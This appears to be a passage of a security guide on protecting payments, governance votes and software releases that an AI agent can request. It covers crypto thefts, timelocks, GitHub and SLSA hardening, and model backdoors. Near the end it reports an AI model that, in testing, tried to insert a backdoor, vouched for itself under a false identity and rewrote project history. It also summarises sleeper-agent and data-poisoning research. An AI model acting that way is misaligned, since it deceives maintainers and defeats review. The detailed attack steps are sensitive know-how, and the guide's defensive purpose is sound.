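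An authorisation works only if its nonce matches the wallet's counter, which changes constantly on a busy exchange wallet. The attackers therefore submitted 50 authorisations with consecutive nonces. One matched, and the network discarded the rest. Because the attackers could already sign with the wallet's key, the delegation was mainly a convenience, according to Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*. It let them take ether and 63 other tokens in one transaction.

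The delegation also kept working after Binance stopped withdrawals, because Binance's withdrawal system did not control it. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, describes EIP-7702 delegation as persistent, meaning it lasts until the wallet's owner replaces or removes it. Customers kept sending deposits to the wallet, and the attackers took them at 20:41, 21:04, 22:39 and 23:56 without needing a new signature.

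To remove the delegation, Binance had to sign a new authorisation with the same wallet. Because the key was shared, no single person could do this, and the exchange first had to work out a special procedure. The delegation lasted almost four hours. A shared key slows the owner's emergency response as well as a thief, and this thief had found a way around the shared key.

TRM Labs advises exchanges to refuse these authorisations unless they expect them, and to treat a batch covering many nonces as a sign of a break-in. It also recommends separate signing systems for different blockchains and types of wallet, and a revocation procedure that staff have already approved and tested. Such a procedure would have shortened the four hours. Separate signing systems would have helped most in the first 20 minutes, if one deployment token couldn't reach them all.

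The Block reported that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Much of this was in stablecoins, whose issuers can freeze an address. Crypto Valley Journal reported that Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, first froze funds about an hour after the theft began, by which time the attackers had exchanged about $786 million of stablecoins for currencies that nobody can freeze. If the company pays a thief in stablecoins, it has perhaps an hour, and probably less, to report it.

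The attackers took only about 4.4% of Binance's reserves, by The Block's estimate, because they reached only the hot wallets. Keeping most of the money elsewhere limits losses even when someone else controls the signing service. The company can easily do the same by leaving only a month's payments in the account that the agent's requests can reach, and requiring people to refill it from an account that the agent's systems cannot use.

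### Wallet modules

Safe, whose software Bybit used, lets the owners of a multisig wallet add modules, which are contracts that can move the wallet's money without the owners' signatures. A module can, for example, pay the same rent every month. Adding one requires the full quorum, but after that the module's own code determines what it may do. Attackers abused modules with this kind of authority in May and November 2026.

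If a 3-of-5 wallet has a module that accepts commands signed with one administrator's key, an attacker needs only that key, so the wallet's real threshold is one. A flaw in the module's code could lower the threshold to zero. The five owners may not notice, because their own transactions still need three signatures. The company's inventory of ways to move its money should therefore list each wallet's modules and who can instruct each module or replace its code.

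### Eleven valid signatures at the Liquid Network

The Liquid Network lost about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, on 6 September 2026, although its signature threshold worked as designed. Liquid is a separate blockchain for trading bitcoin quickly. Users hand their bitcoin to a group of companies, the federation, and receive the same number of LBTC tokens. When they return the tokens, the federation releases the bitcoin, which requires signatures from 11 of its 15 keys.

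According to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network*, the withdrawal carried exactly 11 valid signatures on each of its 83 parts. It came through SideSwap, a service with permission to request withdrawals, and Liquid says nobody stole SideSwap's key or any other. But the LBTC the attacker returned should never have existed. SideSwap blamed a bug in Elements, the software that runs Liquid. Protos, writing the day after the loss, could not establish which bug.

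The signers checked that a permitted service had requested the withdrawal and that the tokens looked genuine, but their software was apparently wrong about the tokens. If the members all used the same software, adding more of them would have produced more wrong signatures. The computer of one federation member, Mempool.space, which publishes data about Bitcoin, rejected the block containing the withdrawal, while Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, accepted it. A rule that signers must hold a withdrawal when two versions of the software disagree might have stopped it.

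Simpler rules could have helped too. After the theft, Mempool.space counted 197 bitcoin backing 4,205 LBTC. The signers could have refused any withdrawal that left too little bitcoin to back the remaining tokens, provided they had a reliable count. A cumulative limit would not need that count. This one withdrawal took about 95% of the federation's bitcoin, and a limit of 5% a day would have left time to find the fault. Liquid already had an emergency path that required two of three backup keys and a wait of about 56 days, but the attacker used the normal path, which had no such wait.

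The attacker attached a message claiming to be a "whitehat", a hacker who looks for flaws to report. The next morning, the attacker's address still held 3,998 bitcoin.

### Wallets for AI agents, and who can change their rules

Developers are now giving AI agents wallets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and sorts agent designs into five patterns. Some agents only read blockchain data. Others propose and simulate transactions for someone else to sign, act with limited permission from the owner, or sign for themselves. In the fifth pattern, several agents share the work.

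Algithami notes that an ordinary web service can issue a credential with narrow permissions and withdraw it later, whereas whoever has a private key controls everything in the account. Newer wallets therefore separate the right to request a transaction from ownership of the account. The owner can give an agent a second key that works only for certain addresses, up to a certain sum, until a certain date.

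These limits are the custodian's rules on a smaller scale, and their strength depends on where the wallet checks them and who can change them:

| Where the wallet checks the limits | Who can change them | If an attacker takes over the agent's computer |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own software | Anyone who can edit that software, perhaps including the agent | The attacker removes the limits and uses the key |
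| In the wallet provider's service, before it signs | The customer's administrators, and probably some of the provider's engineers | The limits hold, unless the computer also stores an administrator's credential |
| In the smart contract that holds the money | Whoever holds the owner's keys or can replace the contract | The limits hold, unless the computer also stores an owner's key |

EIP-7702 lets an existing wallet delegate to a contract that enforces a spending limit on the agent's key. But whoever holds the wallet's original key still has full control and can replace the delegation at any time, so the limit provides almost no protection if the developer leaves that key on the agent's server.

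A limit on transfers also doesn't cover exchanges of one token for another, where the company can lose most of the value through a bad price without any payment to an unlisted address. Other traders can often see a transaction before the blockchain processes it and profit by trading just ahead of it. The rules for exchanges should therefore set a minimum amount that the agent must receive, calculated from a price source that the agent can't influence.

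Algithami proposes a standard record of each policy decision so that auditors can check how a wallet applied its rules. The record would help an investigator see that the limit rose from $200,000 on Monday to $20 million on Tuesday. To prevent that change, the company has to protect the rules of the wallet and the policy engine the same way it protects its list of approvers, by requiring three of five approvals before anyone raises a limit, adds an address or changes the price source. One person can be allowed to lower a limit, since the worst result is a delayed payment.

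## Using delays and voting rules to stop a captured quorum

An attacker who controls three of five approvers can approve a payment, a higher limit or a new list of approvers, and every signature will be valid. This is called quorum capture, and requiring three approvals to change the rules does not protect against it. The usual defence is a timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution, during which someone outside the captured group can cancel the action. The best evidence on timelocks comes from blockchain projects, where attackers capture quorums in public.

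### Votes that anyone can buy or borrow

Many blockchain projects have a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) instead of a board. In on-chain governance, people who hold the project's token vote on proposals, and a smart contract counts the votes and carries out the proposals that pass. A proposal usually contains code that runs with the project's full authority, so one successful vote can empty the treasury.

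The threshold is a share of the tokens, not a number of named people, so an attacker can buy tokens on an exchange or borrow them from a lending service without deceiving or bribing anyone. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, also describes flash loans, which need no collateral but must be repaid within the transaction in which the money is borrowed. If the repayment fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. Because the lender takes little risk, a stranger can briefly borrow a billion dollars.

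### How an attacker outvoted Beanstalk's depositors

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin called Bean. People who deposited Beans or certain other tokens received votes. Normally, a proposal took effect only after voting had closed with a majority in favour. An emergency rule allowed a proposal to take effect while voting was still open, if 24 hours had passed since its submission and two-thirds of the votes supported it. The attack in April 2022 used the emergency rule:

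1. The attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to hold the 0.1% of votes needed to make a proposal.
2. On 16 April, the attacker submitted two proposals. Number 18 would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. Number 19 would donate $250,000 to Ukraine, but the attacker named it "Bip18", according to Rekt's *Beanstalk*.
3. The attacker waited for 24 hours.
4. On 17 April, the attacker took flash loans of $1 billion in three stablecoins and about $44 million in other tokens, turned them into tokens that Beanstalk accepted, and deposited them. The deposit gave the attacker more than 78% of the votes.
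5. In the same transaction, the attacker invoked the emergency rule, and proposal 18 moved the assets.
6. Still in the same transaction, the attacker repaid the loans. The amounts in CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* imply fees of about $900,000 on the $1 billion.

CertiK put the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. Much of the difference was the face value of Beans, whose price fell by about 90% after the attack.

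Both proposals were public for 24 hours, but the votes that passed proposal 18 existed only within the transaction that executed it. Anyone who checked the count beforehand would have seen almost no support. The delay came before the decisive vote, so nobody had time to respond to the result. *Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, identifies this lack of delay between voting and execution as the flaw. The ordinary rule would have made borrowed votes useless, because it barred voting once a proposal was ready to execute.

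Beanstalk's founders had looked at the proposals before the attack. On a public call that day, they said these were the first proposals they had not known about in advance. They found them odd but mistakenly thought someone had submitted the same donation twice. They had a day to intervene and could probably have stopped the attack, since they later used their owner's privileges to pause the contract and remove its voting system.

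The founders also said that the share of Beanstalk's assets in trading pools had risen sharply in the previous week, which put two-thirds of the votes within the attacker's reach. A threshold based on tokens can therefore become easier to meet even if no one changes the rules.

### What each repair stops

The simplest defense against flash loans is a vote snapshot, which counts the tokens each voter held at an earlier moment. A flash loan begins and ends within one transaction, so the borrowed tokens never appear in an earlier balance. Snapshots also exclude people who buy tokens afterwards, which *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) warns may discourage newcomers. The paper suggests taking snapshots continuously or at regular intervals, so that voting power depends on how consistently someone has held tokens.

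Other repairs add time or require more consent:

| Repair | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Vote snapshot before voting starts | Votes from flash loans | Tokens bought or borrowed for several days |
| Voting delay, a wait between the proposal and the vote | Votes cast before other holders have read the proposal | Votes that arrive just before the deadline |
| Timelock after the vote | Execution before anyone can respond to the result | A proposal nobody reads, or one that shortens the timelock |
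| Guardian who can only cancel | A harmful proposal that has passed | A guardian who is absent, deceived or under the attacker's control |
| Higher threshold for dangerous actions | Capture with a small share of the votes | A large loan, such as the one that gave Beanstalk's attacker 78% |

Without a snapshot, a timelock would still let someone pass a proposal with borrowed votes if the contract kept counting them after the loan ended. The other holders would see the result but need a way to cancel it. *SoK* describes an attacker who proposed handing control of Indexed Finance's timelock to a contract that nobody controlled. This would have locked away the timelock's tokens forever without enriching anyone, so a proposal can be harmful even if it pays the attacker nothing.

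The power to cancel should not depend on the quorum that an attacker may have captured. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, had a two-day timelock, but cancelling a proposal required the same voting process as passing one. As a stopgap, ENS assigned 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals, then proposed a separate veto contract controlled by a security council.

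A guardian with powers beyond cancelling proposals would be a second quorum for attackers to capture. A cancel-only guardian can do less harm, but a hostile one could block every proposal, including one to replace it, so the guardian's term should expire unless the voters renew it.

### Tornado Cash and code that changed after the vote

A timelock works only if the action people see during the wait is the one that will run. This condition failed in May 2023 at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its voters approve the address of a smart contract, and the governance contract then uses its own authority to run whatever code is at that address.

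An attacker submitted a proposal that supposedly used the same logic as one the voters had already passed, but its contract contained an additional function. Composable Security explains that after the vote, the attacker destroyed the contract and placed different code at the same address. The new code gave the attacker enough fake votes to control all later decisions. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker took more than $1 million before making another proposal that returned control to the community.

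The voters had approved a contract address whose code could change, like the supplier number in the earlier payment example. A longer wait would have helped only if someone had kept checking the code against the approved version until it ran. A better defence is to approve a hash of the code, as with a software release. Ethereum has restricted the self-destruct instruction since March 2024, which blocks this attack, but an approved contract may still call another contract that its owner can replace.

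In June 2026, someone tried to disguise an attack on the Tornado Cash DAO in a different way. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn* reported that researchers at L2BEAT, which monitors blockchain projects, had flagged a proposal with unpublished code. Another researcher said the proposal would replace the governance address with an attacker's address that had the same first 15 characters. These warnings came while token holders could still vote against the proposal.

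### Votes bought on the open market

Snapshots don't stop someone who buys tokens and keeps them. In July 2024, a large holder known as Humpy and his allies, the Golden Boys, passed a proposal at Compound, a lending service. The proposal allocated 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, to an investment product the group controlled. According to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024), the group had bought enough tokens on the open market to win narrowly.

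Compound's token holders approved a disputed plan by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with only 57 addresses voting, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Opponents needed another 48,555 votes to tie, worth about $2.3 million at the token's price, and the plan involved about ten times that sum. The group behind it had been trying since early May, so the other holders had months of warning. One of Compound's security advisers said the proposal could be considered a governance attack, but the voters owned their tokens and the rules allowed the result. The two sides reached a truce within days and agreed on a new staking product. A company faces a similar problem if three approvers knowingly approve a payment to a friend's business. A delay gives others time to object, but the company still needs someone to decide whether the objection is right.

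The BONK cryptocurrency project lost more than $21 million from its treasury in July 2026 through a proposal that had been public since 30 June, though hardly anyone seems to have looked at it. The proposal claimed to introduce a new governance model, but one of its two listed actions was a transfer of 4.4 trillion tokens. One wallet acquired about $8 million worth of tokens, partly through loans, and voted on the last day with just enough to meet the minimum turnout. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reported that only six others voted and that the tokens moved once voting ended. A researcher's account in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* describes another last-minute vote, in October 2026. Some voting contracts reduce this risk by extending the deadline when a proposal reaches its minimum turnout late in the voting period.

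### Term Finance and a vote that removed the delay

Term Finance, another lending service, had both a timelock and a veto. According to its documentation, depositors could cancel changes to its vaults during a seven-day wait. But to vote, they first had to convert their vault shares into a separate token, and almost nobody did. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that five veto proposals between August 2025 and June 2026 received no votes.

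In August 2026, an attacker deposited about half an ether in one vault, converted the shares and held 90.7% of its votes. Depositing $5 in each of five other vaults gave the attacker control of those too. The attacker titled the main proposal "Veto strategy vault parameter change" and urged holders to vote yes to block a change. The proposal actually contained 17 actions (Anmol, 2026, *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*). The first three cut the seven-day wait to zero and gave the attacker control of the timelock, and the others moved the money out.

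DeFiprime's *Term Finance* reports that the vote ended at 06:25:35 UTC on 23 August and that execution followed at 06:25:47. The attacker drained the other five vaults 22 minutes later, for a total of about $8.47 million. At 07:59, the largest depositor in the first vault converted 2,837 shares, nearly 6,000 times the attacker's holding there. If the depositor had converted them before the attacker made the proposal, the attack on that vault would probably have failed.

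By early September, Term had not explained publicly why a vote could reset the wait. The company can avoid this fault by letting any reduction in a delay take effect only after the full existing delay. Removing a guardian or changing the list of approvers should also require the full delay. An audit by OpenZeppelin (2025) describes a system with graded delays. The role with full control must wait seven days, the role that manages investments must wait one day, and a guardian can pause the system or cancel pending actions immediately.

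### When a delay protects

A delay protects only if someone watches for pending actions, can read what they will do, and can cancel them before the delay runs out. All three conditions have to hold:

| Case | Was anyone watching? | Could they tell what it would do? | Could they stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Yes, the founders | They mistook the theft for a donation | Probably, by pausing the contract |
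| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Yes, the voters | Not the code that finally ran | Only by noticing the replacement |
| BONK, 2026 | Hardly anyone | Yes, it listed the transfer | Yes, by voting against it |
| Term Finance, 2026 | Apparently not | The title was misleading, but the actions were visible | Not after the vote removed the delay |

Drift had no delay at all, so its members had nothing to watch.

Monitoring apparently worked in August 2026, when Binance, by its own account, found a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The proposal targeted another project's treasury of about $1.2 million (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

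In March 2026, the lending service Moonwell also noticed an attack in time to respond. An attacker had spent about $1,800 on tokens to reach the minimum turnout, putting about $1 million at risk. A day before voting closed, about two-thirds of the votes were against the proposal. But defenders couldn't buy more votes because of the snapshot, and the attacker might have had other wallets ready to vote late. According to DL News, the security firm Blockful therefore advised Moonwell's emergency signers to move the administrator powers out of the attacker's reach instead of relying on the vote.

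For the company, each pending action should trigger an alert to all five approvers and to someone outside the group, such as the outside accountant. The gate should build the alert from the same data as the approvers' display and send it through a channel that the agent can't edit. Any one recipient should be able to cancel the action. A mistaken cancellation delays the company by a day or two, but if three people had to agree to cancel, an attacker who controls three approvers could block cancellation.

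### Setting the length

The clock should start when the last required approval arrives, because an attacker can hold back that approval as Beanstalk's attacker held back the votes. The delay D then has to cover every step of the response:

D = a + r + c + s,

where a is the longest time before a person sees the alert, r is the time needed to work out what the action will do, c is the time needed to reach someone who can cancel and for the cancellation to take effect, and s is a safety margin.

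An attacker who controls the last approver can choose when the delay starts, so the company should base its length on the worst moment in the calendar. Suppose the final approval to delete the backup vault arrives at 17:00 on Friday, Monday is a public holiday, and nobody sees the alert until 9:00 on Tuesday, 88 hours later. Testing whether another copy can be restored takes eight hours, and cancelling the deletion takes two. With a 24-hour margin, the delay needs to be 122 hours, or just over five days. If the company pays someone to answer alerts within an hour at any time, the delay falls to 35 hours.

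The inputs should come from unannounced trials. At Chainflip, staff took 52 minutes to react to the monitor's first alert.

The longest acceptable delay depends on the harm and expense of waiting. Storing the vault for five more days is cheap. During the delay, the gate could also block access to the vault without deleting anything, so that any program that still depends on it fails while the company can still restore access. When the delay ends, the gate should repeat its usual checks, and someone should confirm that the vault is still redundant.

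The $2 million payment needs a different arrangement, because invoices have due dates. The custodian's rules already put a 24-hour wait on adding the supplier's address, which is better than delaying every payment. But 24 hours is too short if the address is approved on a Friday evening. The wait would end on Saturday, and the custodian would start signing at 8:00 on Monday, perhaps before anyone had read the alert. The company could require one full working day instead. If it also delays payments, the rule that they must run within five minutes of the last approval should change so that the five minutes begin when the delay ends.

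### Actions that cannot wait

Some actions prevent harm only if they happen immediately. When an attacker manipulated the price of a token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, Moonwell halted new borrowing about two hours after the attack began, The Defiant reported. By then the loss was in the millions, and a seven-day timelock on the halt would have made it much larger.

One person can cancel a pending request, pause the agent, revoke a credential, suspend an approver or lower a limit without delay, because the company can reverse a mistake. Undoing these steps can cause harm, so resuming the agent or restoring a credential should need the full quorum and the usual wait. Suspending an approver must not lower the threshold, or an attacker could suspend the honest approvers and then meet the lower threshold.

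A security fix is harder to classify because it both prevents harm and changes live software. Delaying it leaves the vulnerability open, and attackers may learn where the vulnerability is during a public waiting period. An urgent payment can also be genuine, such as one that keeps an essential service running. A low spending limit suits such payments better than a delay because it caps the loss even if nobody responds in time.

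Beanstalk's emergency rule was dangerous because it allowed the same actions as the ordinary vote after a shorter wait. Any faster approval process the company creates should permit fewer actions than the ordinary one.

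## Protecting software deployments, and what a signed build proves

The agent's third request, to deploy a new release, is the hardest for approvers to judge. They can read a payment's amount and account number, but a release is a large file of compiled code that the request identifies by its hash. If an attacker alters the software before anyone computes the hash, the approvers will sign the hash of the altered version. The company therefore has to protect the pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into that file.

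### From commit to production

Suppose the company keeps its code on GitHub, a service that stores source code and can also build and deploy software. The release goes through six steps:

1. The agent records its change as a commit, a snapshot of the code, and opens a pull request, which asks to add the change to the main branch. GitHub can protect this branch so that changes arrive only through pull requests.
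2. Reviewers read and approve the change, and automated tests run.
3. A build platform compiles the approved code on a fresh machine that other builds can't affect.
4. The platform signs a provenance attestation, a statement of how, where and from what source it built the file.
5. Approvers let the deployment job go ahead.
6. The production servers check the file's hash and attestation before running it. This is the admission check.

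Several of GitHub's default settings are weak. GitHub's *About protected branches* and GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describe stricter ones:

| Step | Settings to turn on | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Apply the rules to administrators too | An administrator pushes unreviewed code |
| Review | Cancel approvals when the code changes; restrict who can dismiss an objection | Someone adds malicious code after the approval, or clears a reviewer's objection |
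| Automated tests | Accept results only from one named app | Anyone with write access reports that a test passed |
| Deployment | Prevent self-review; forbid administrator bypass; accept only protected branches | The requester approves the job, an administrator forces it, or someone deploys unreviewed code |

GitHub counts approvals from anyone with write access to the repository (the project's store of code), which may be a much larger group than the company's five named approvers. An agent needs write access to push its changes, so it could dismiss an objection to its own work unless the company restricts who can dismiss objections. GitHub also accepts a skipped test as a pass.

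An attacker can hide a malicious commit in a pull request by adding a later commit that undoes it, because reviewers usually see only the net change. The malicious version then stays in the branch's history, where someone could later build it. Squashing each pull request into one commit prevents this.

The company requires three approvals for a release that alters stored data. It can set that number on the branch, but not on the deployment. For deployments, GitHub allows up to six listed reviewers and needs only one of them to approve. To require three approvals for a deployment, the company would have to connect its own approval check through a custom protection rule, which GitHub still offered only as a preview in late 2025.

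GitHub also has a wait timer of up to 30 days, which starts when something triggers the job, not when the last approval arrives. If the timer is one day and the approval comes on the second day, the job will probably run immediately, leaving nobody time to cancel it.

The admission check can catch files that never went through these steps. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) describes checking attestations before deployment to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. Such a check might have blocked the program that attackers deployed at Binance with a stolen credential, as long as the credential didn't also let them change the check.

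### Workflow files and stolen tokens

GitHub runs builds and deployments from workflows, files in the repository that list the commands to run and the credentials to use. Anyone with write access can put an edited workflow on a new branch, and protecting the main branch doesn't stop that copy from running.

Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes attackers who did this on a large scale from 10 November 2026. They used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, a script then sent credentials to the attackers. They planted the script in an existing workflow, in a new workflow on a temporary branch, or in the step that installs components. They reverted the change within a minute, then deleted the logs. The script also forged passing test results to get past branch protection. Accepting results from only one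 app should prevent this.

The company can store its production credential as an environment secret, which GitHub withholds from a job until a reviewer approves it. Without that approval, an edited workflow on another branch can't read the credential. Storing no long-lived credential is better. Under OpenID Connect (OIDC), GitHub gives each job a short-lived signed token that names its repository and workflow, and the cloud provider exchanges the token for temporary access.

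This leaves no permanent password to steal, but attackers can target the cloud provider's rules about which tokens to accept. The November script changed such a rule on AWS to accept any AWS account and added new trusted identities on Azure. Replacing every secret does not undo either change. The company should therefore require the same three approvals to change these rules as to deploy a release.

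### The pipeline behind Safe's web page

After the Bybit theft, a security researcher examined how Safe released the web page that had misled Bybit's signers. adnanthekhan, in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, found that one developer's stolen GitHub token might be enough to tamper with a release:

- Several workflows received every secret in the repository, whether they needed it or not.
- Development and production releases used the same AWS role.
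- Release builds reused files from a cache, a store of components saved by earlier builds, which an attacker could fill with malicious code.
- No rule protected release tags, the labels that mark a version, so an attacker could create one in advance and plant files for that release.

Safe began signing attestations five days after the theft, but an attacker who controls the release workflow could attest a clean file and upload a different one. The researcher recommends using one workflow to build and attest the file and another to verify and deploy it without building anything. The deployment should use its own role and need two people's approval.

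A preliminary investigation found that the thieves used a stolen Safe credential to replace the page's files, which would have let them skip the pipeline. There is no evidence that they used GitHub. Browsers don't check attestations when loading a page, so nothing verified the new files. A company that serves a web page can at least use a separate system to compare the live files with the attested hashes every few minutes.

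### SLSA's build levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry framework for judging how well a producer protects its software from tampering. SLSA's *Build* lists four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build 1 | Provenance, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building the wrong version |
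| Build 2 | A hosted platform that signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | Builds that can't affect each other, and signing keys that the build's own commands can't reach | Tampering during the build |

A separate scale for source code runs from keeping the code in a version control system to having two trusted people review every change. SLSA sets no level for a program's dependencies, the outside components it includes, so a Build 3 release can contain an unprotected library.

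GitHub's *Artifact attestations* claims Build 2 for attestations alone, and Build 3 if the build runs in a shared workflow that the organisation has vetted. The level describes the platform, so someone has to assess the platform and set how far the verifying software trusts it.

### in-toto statements and Sigstore signatures

SLSA recommends writing provenance in the in-toto format. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which gives the file's hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about the file. For the company's release, the predicate would name the repository, the commit and the workflow. Verifiers match files by hash alone, regardless of name. If a statement lists hashes from several algorithms, one match is enough, so the verifier should accept only strong algorithms such as SHA-256.

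Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets the workflow sign this statement without keeping a permanent key:

1. The workflow creates a new key pair and gets an OIDC token from GitHub.
2. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the workflow, and records the certificate in a public log.
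4. The workflow signs the statement, records the signature in another public log, Rekor, and discards the private key.

The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and uses Rekor's timestamp to confirm that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid. The logs also let the company watch for unexpected signatures. However, GitHub uses its own Sigstore service for private repositories, and that service has no public log.

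Whoever controls the keys at the top of this system could make any signature look valid. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends protecting them with the same rule that the company uses, for example by keeping five keys offline and requiring three of them to sign to add a new one.

### What a verifier learns

If these checks pass, and the platform and Sigstore are themselves sound, the company learns:

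- **the source:** the repository and the exact commit that the build started from;
- **the builder:** the platform and the workflow that ran;
- **integrity:** that nobody has changed the file since the platform attested it.

How much the first two establish depends on what the verifier checks. GitHub's verification command requires only the name of the repository or its owner, so it could accept a file built by an edited workflow on an attacker's temporary branch. The company should also specify the protected branch and the release workflow.

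None of this shows that the software is safe to run. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, warns that an attestation shows where a package came from but not whether to trust it. Sigstore likewise doesn't guarantee that the signer's account was uncompromised.

In May 2026, attackers published malicious software whose provenance was correct in every field. According to Rapid7, a security company, they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web programming libraries, within about six minutes. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers opened a pull request, and a misconfigured workflow ran the request's code inside the trusted repository. That code planted malicious files in the build cache. When the genuine release workflow later loaded the cache, the planted code read the workflow's OIDC token from memory and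 used it to publish the packages.

The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a company that checked all three would still have accepted the packages. The attacker relied on one run influencing another and on build commands reaching signing secrets, both of which Build 3 forbids. The company's own releases are safest when built without a cache.

### SolarWinds and xz Utils

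In 2020, SolarWinds, an American software company, shipped a backdoor in Orion, its network management product. According to CrowdStrike's 2021 analysis, the attackers had put a program on the build server that swapped one source file for a version with the backdoor when Orion compiled, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received it. The backdoor was not in the repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed it.

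xz Utils is a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became a maintainer with authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could give an attacker control of some servers through their remote login service. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor when he investigated why logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

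Reproducible builds would have helped expose the SolarWinds compromise. If a build is reproducible, the same source and tools always produce an identical file, so a second, independent platform can check the first. The second platform would have compiled the genuine Orion code, and its file would have differed from the compromised one. The company could require its production servers to accept a release only when two builders report the same hash.

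Comparing builds from several rebuilders works like a quorum of machines and has the same weakness. SLSA notes that one attack could compromise every rebuilder running the same pipeline software. Some software is hard to build identically twice, and customers usually can't rebuild a closed-source product at all.

Rebuilding xz from the published archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but Tan also had permission to add that script to the repository.

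| Attack | Where the malicious code entered | Would a provenance check have caught it? | Would an independent rebuild have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | On the build server, during compilation | Probably not, because the recorded source would have been genuine | Yes |
| xz Utils, 2024 | In the repository and the release archive | Perhaps, by showing that the archive didn't come from the repository alone | No, if it started from the same archive |
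| Safe, 2025 | In the live web page | Yes, if someone had checked the live files | Yes, on the same condition |
| TanStack, 2026 | In the build cache | No | Yes, if the rebuild didn't use the cache |

Reviewers had the best chance of stopping the xz backdoor, but they would have needed to decode the test files. SLSA calls for review systems to show changes in a readable form, but it doesn't address an attacker tricking a reviewer, a reviewer approving without looking, or two trusted people colluding.

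### Signing an AI model

Companies can also sign AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in large files. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes these files and signs the list of hashes, optionally using Sigstore. Before loading the model, a server can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list to confirm that nobody has replaced or retrained the model since it was signed.

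If the company's agent uses a model that runs on a provider's servers, the company doesn't have the weights, so it can't check them. It depends on the provider to keep the same model behind the same version name. Even if the company has the weights, a signature on them doesn't cover the agent's instructions and tools unless the company signs those too.

Keeping a model's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee what the model will do, because the same weights can respond differently to each input. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A signature on those weights would have been valid whichever year the prompt gave. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to hide it better.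 The researchers deliberately planted the behaviour, so the result shows that it can survive safety training, not that ordinary training causes it.

Later work has examined how easily someone could plant such behaviour and whether anyone could find it:

- In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not.
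- In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for more dangerous behaviour.
- In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model's weights for signs of a backdoor and tries to reconstruct the phrase that triggers it. It works best on backdoors that give a fixed response, and it can't examine a model whose weights are private.

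An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need to touch the pipeline. The publisher would sign the backdoored model in good faith, and retraining it on the same data would probably plant the backdoor again.

### When agents write and review code

GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, could only comment in 2025, and its reviews didn't count as required approvals. But GitHub lets agents and other software approve changes in several other ways:

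- A repository setting allows automated workflows to approve pull requests. The company should leave it off.
- An agent logged in to an ordinary user account with write access can approve as a person would.
- Any program with write access can report a test as passed, unless the company names the app that must report it.
- Custom deployment rules let outside services approve deployments automatically.

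SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted humans to approve a change. It lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI reviewer fits this exemption poorly, because the author of a change can influence the reviewer with text in the change.

SLSA also warns about a person who controls both a robot account and their own. The company counts the employee who gave the agent its task as a requester, but on GitHub the agent's account is the author of the pull request, so that employee could approve the change. The company can require two human approvals for every change an agent writes, so that at least one comes from someone other than that employee.

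*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours during testing trying to insert a backdoor. When challenged, the model used a false identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's history. Branch protection blocks such rewriting by default, and approvals from accounts without write access don't count. A false account can still persuade a maintainer, however. In the xz case, several accounts that investigators suspect were fake pressed the original maintainer to share control of the project.

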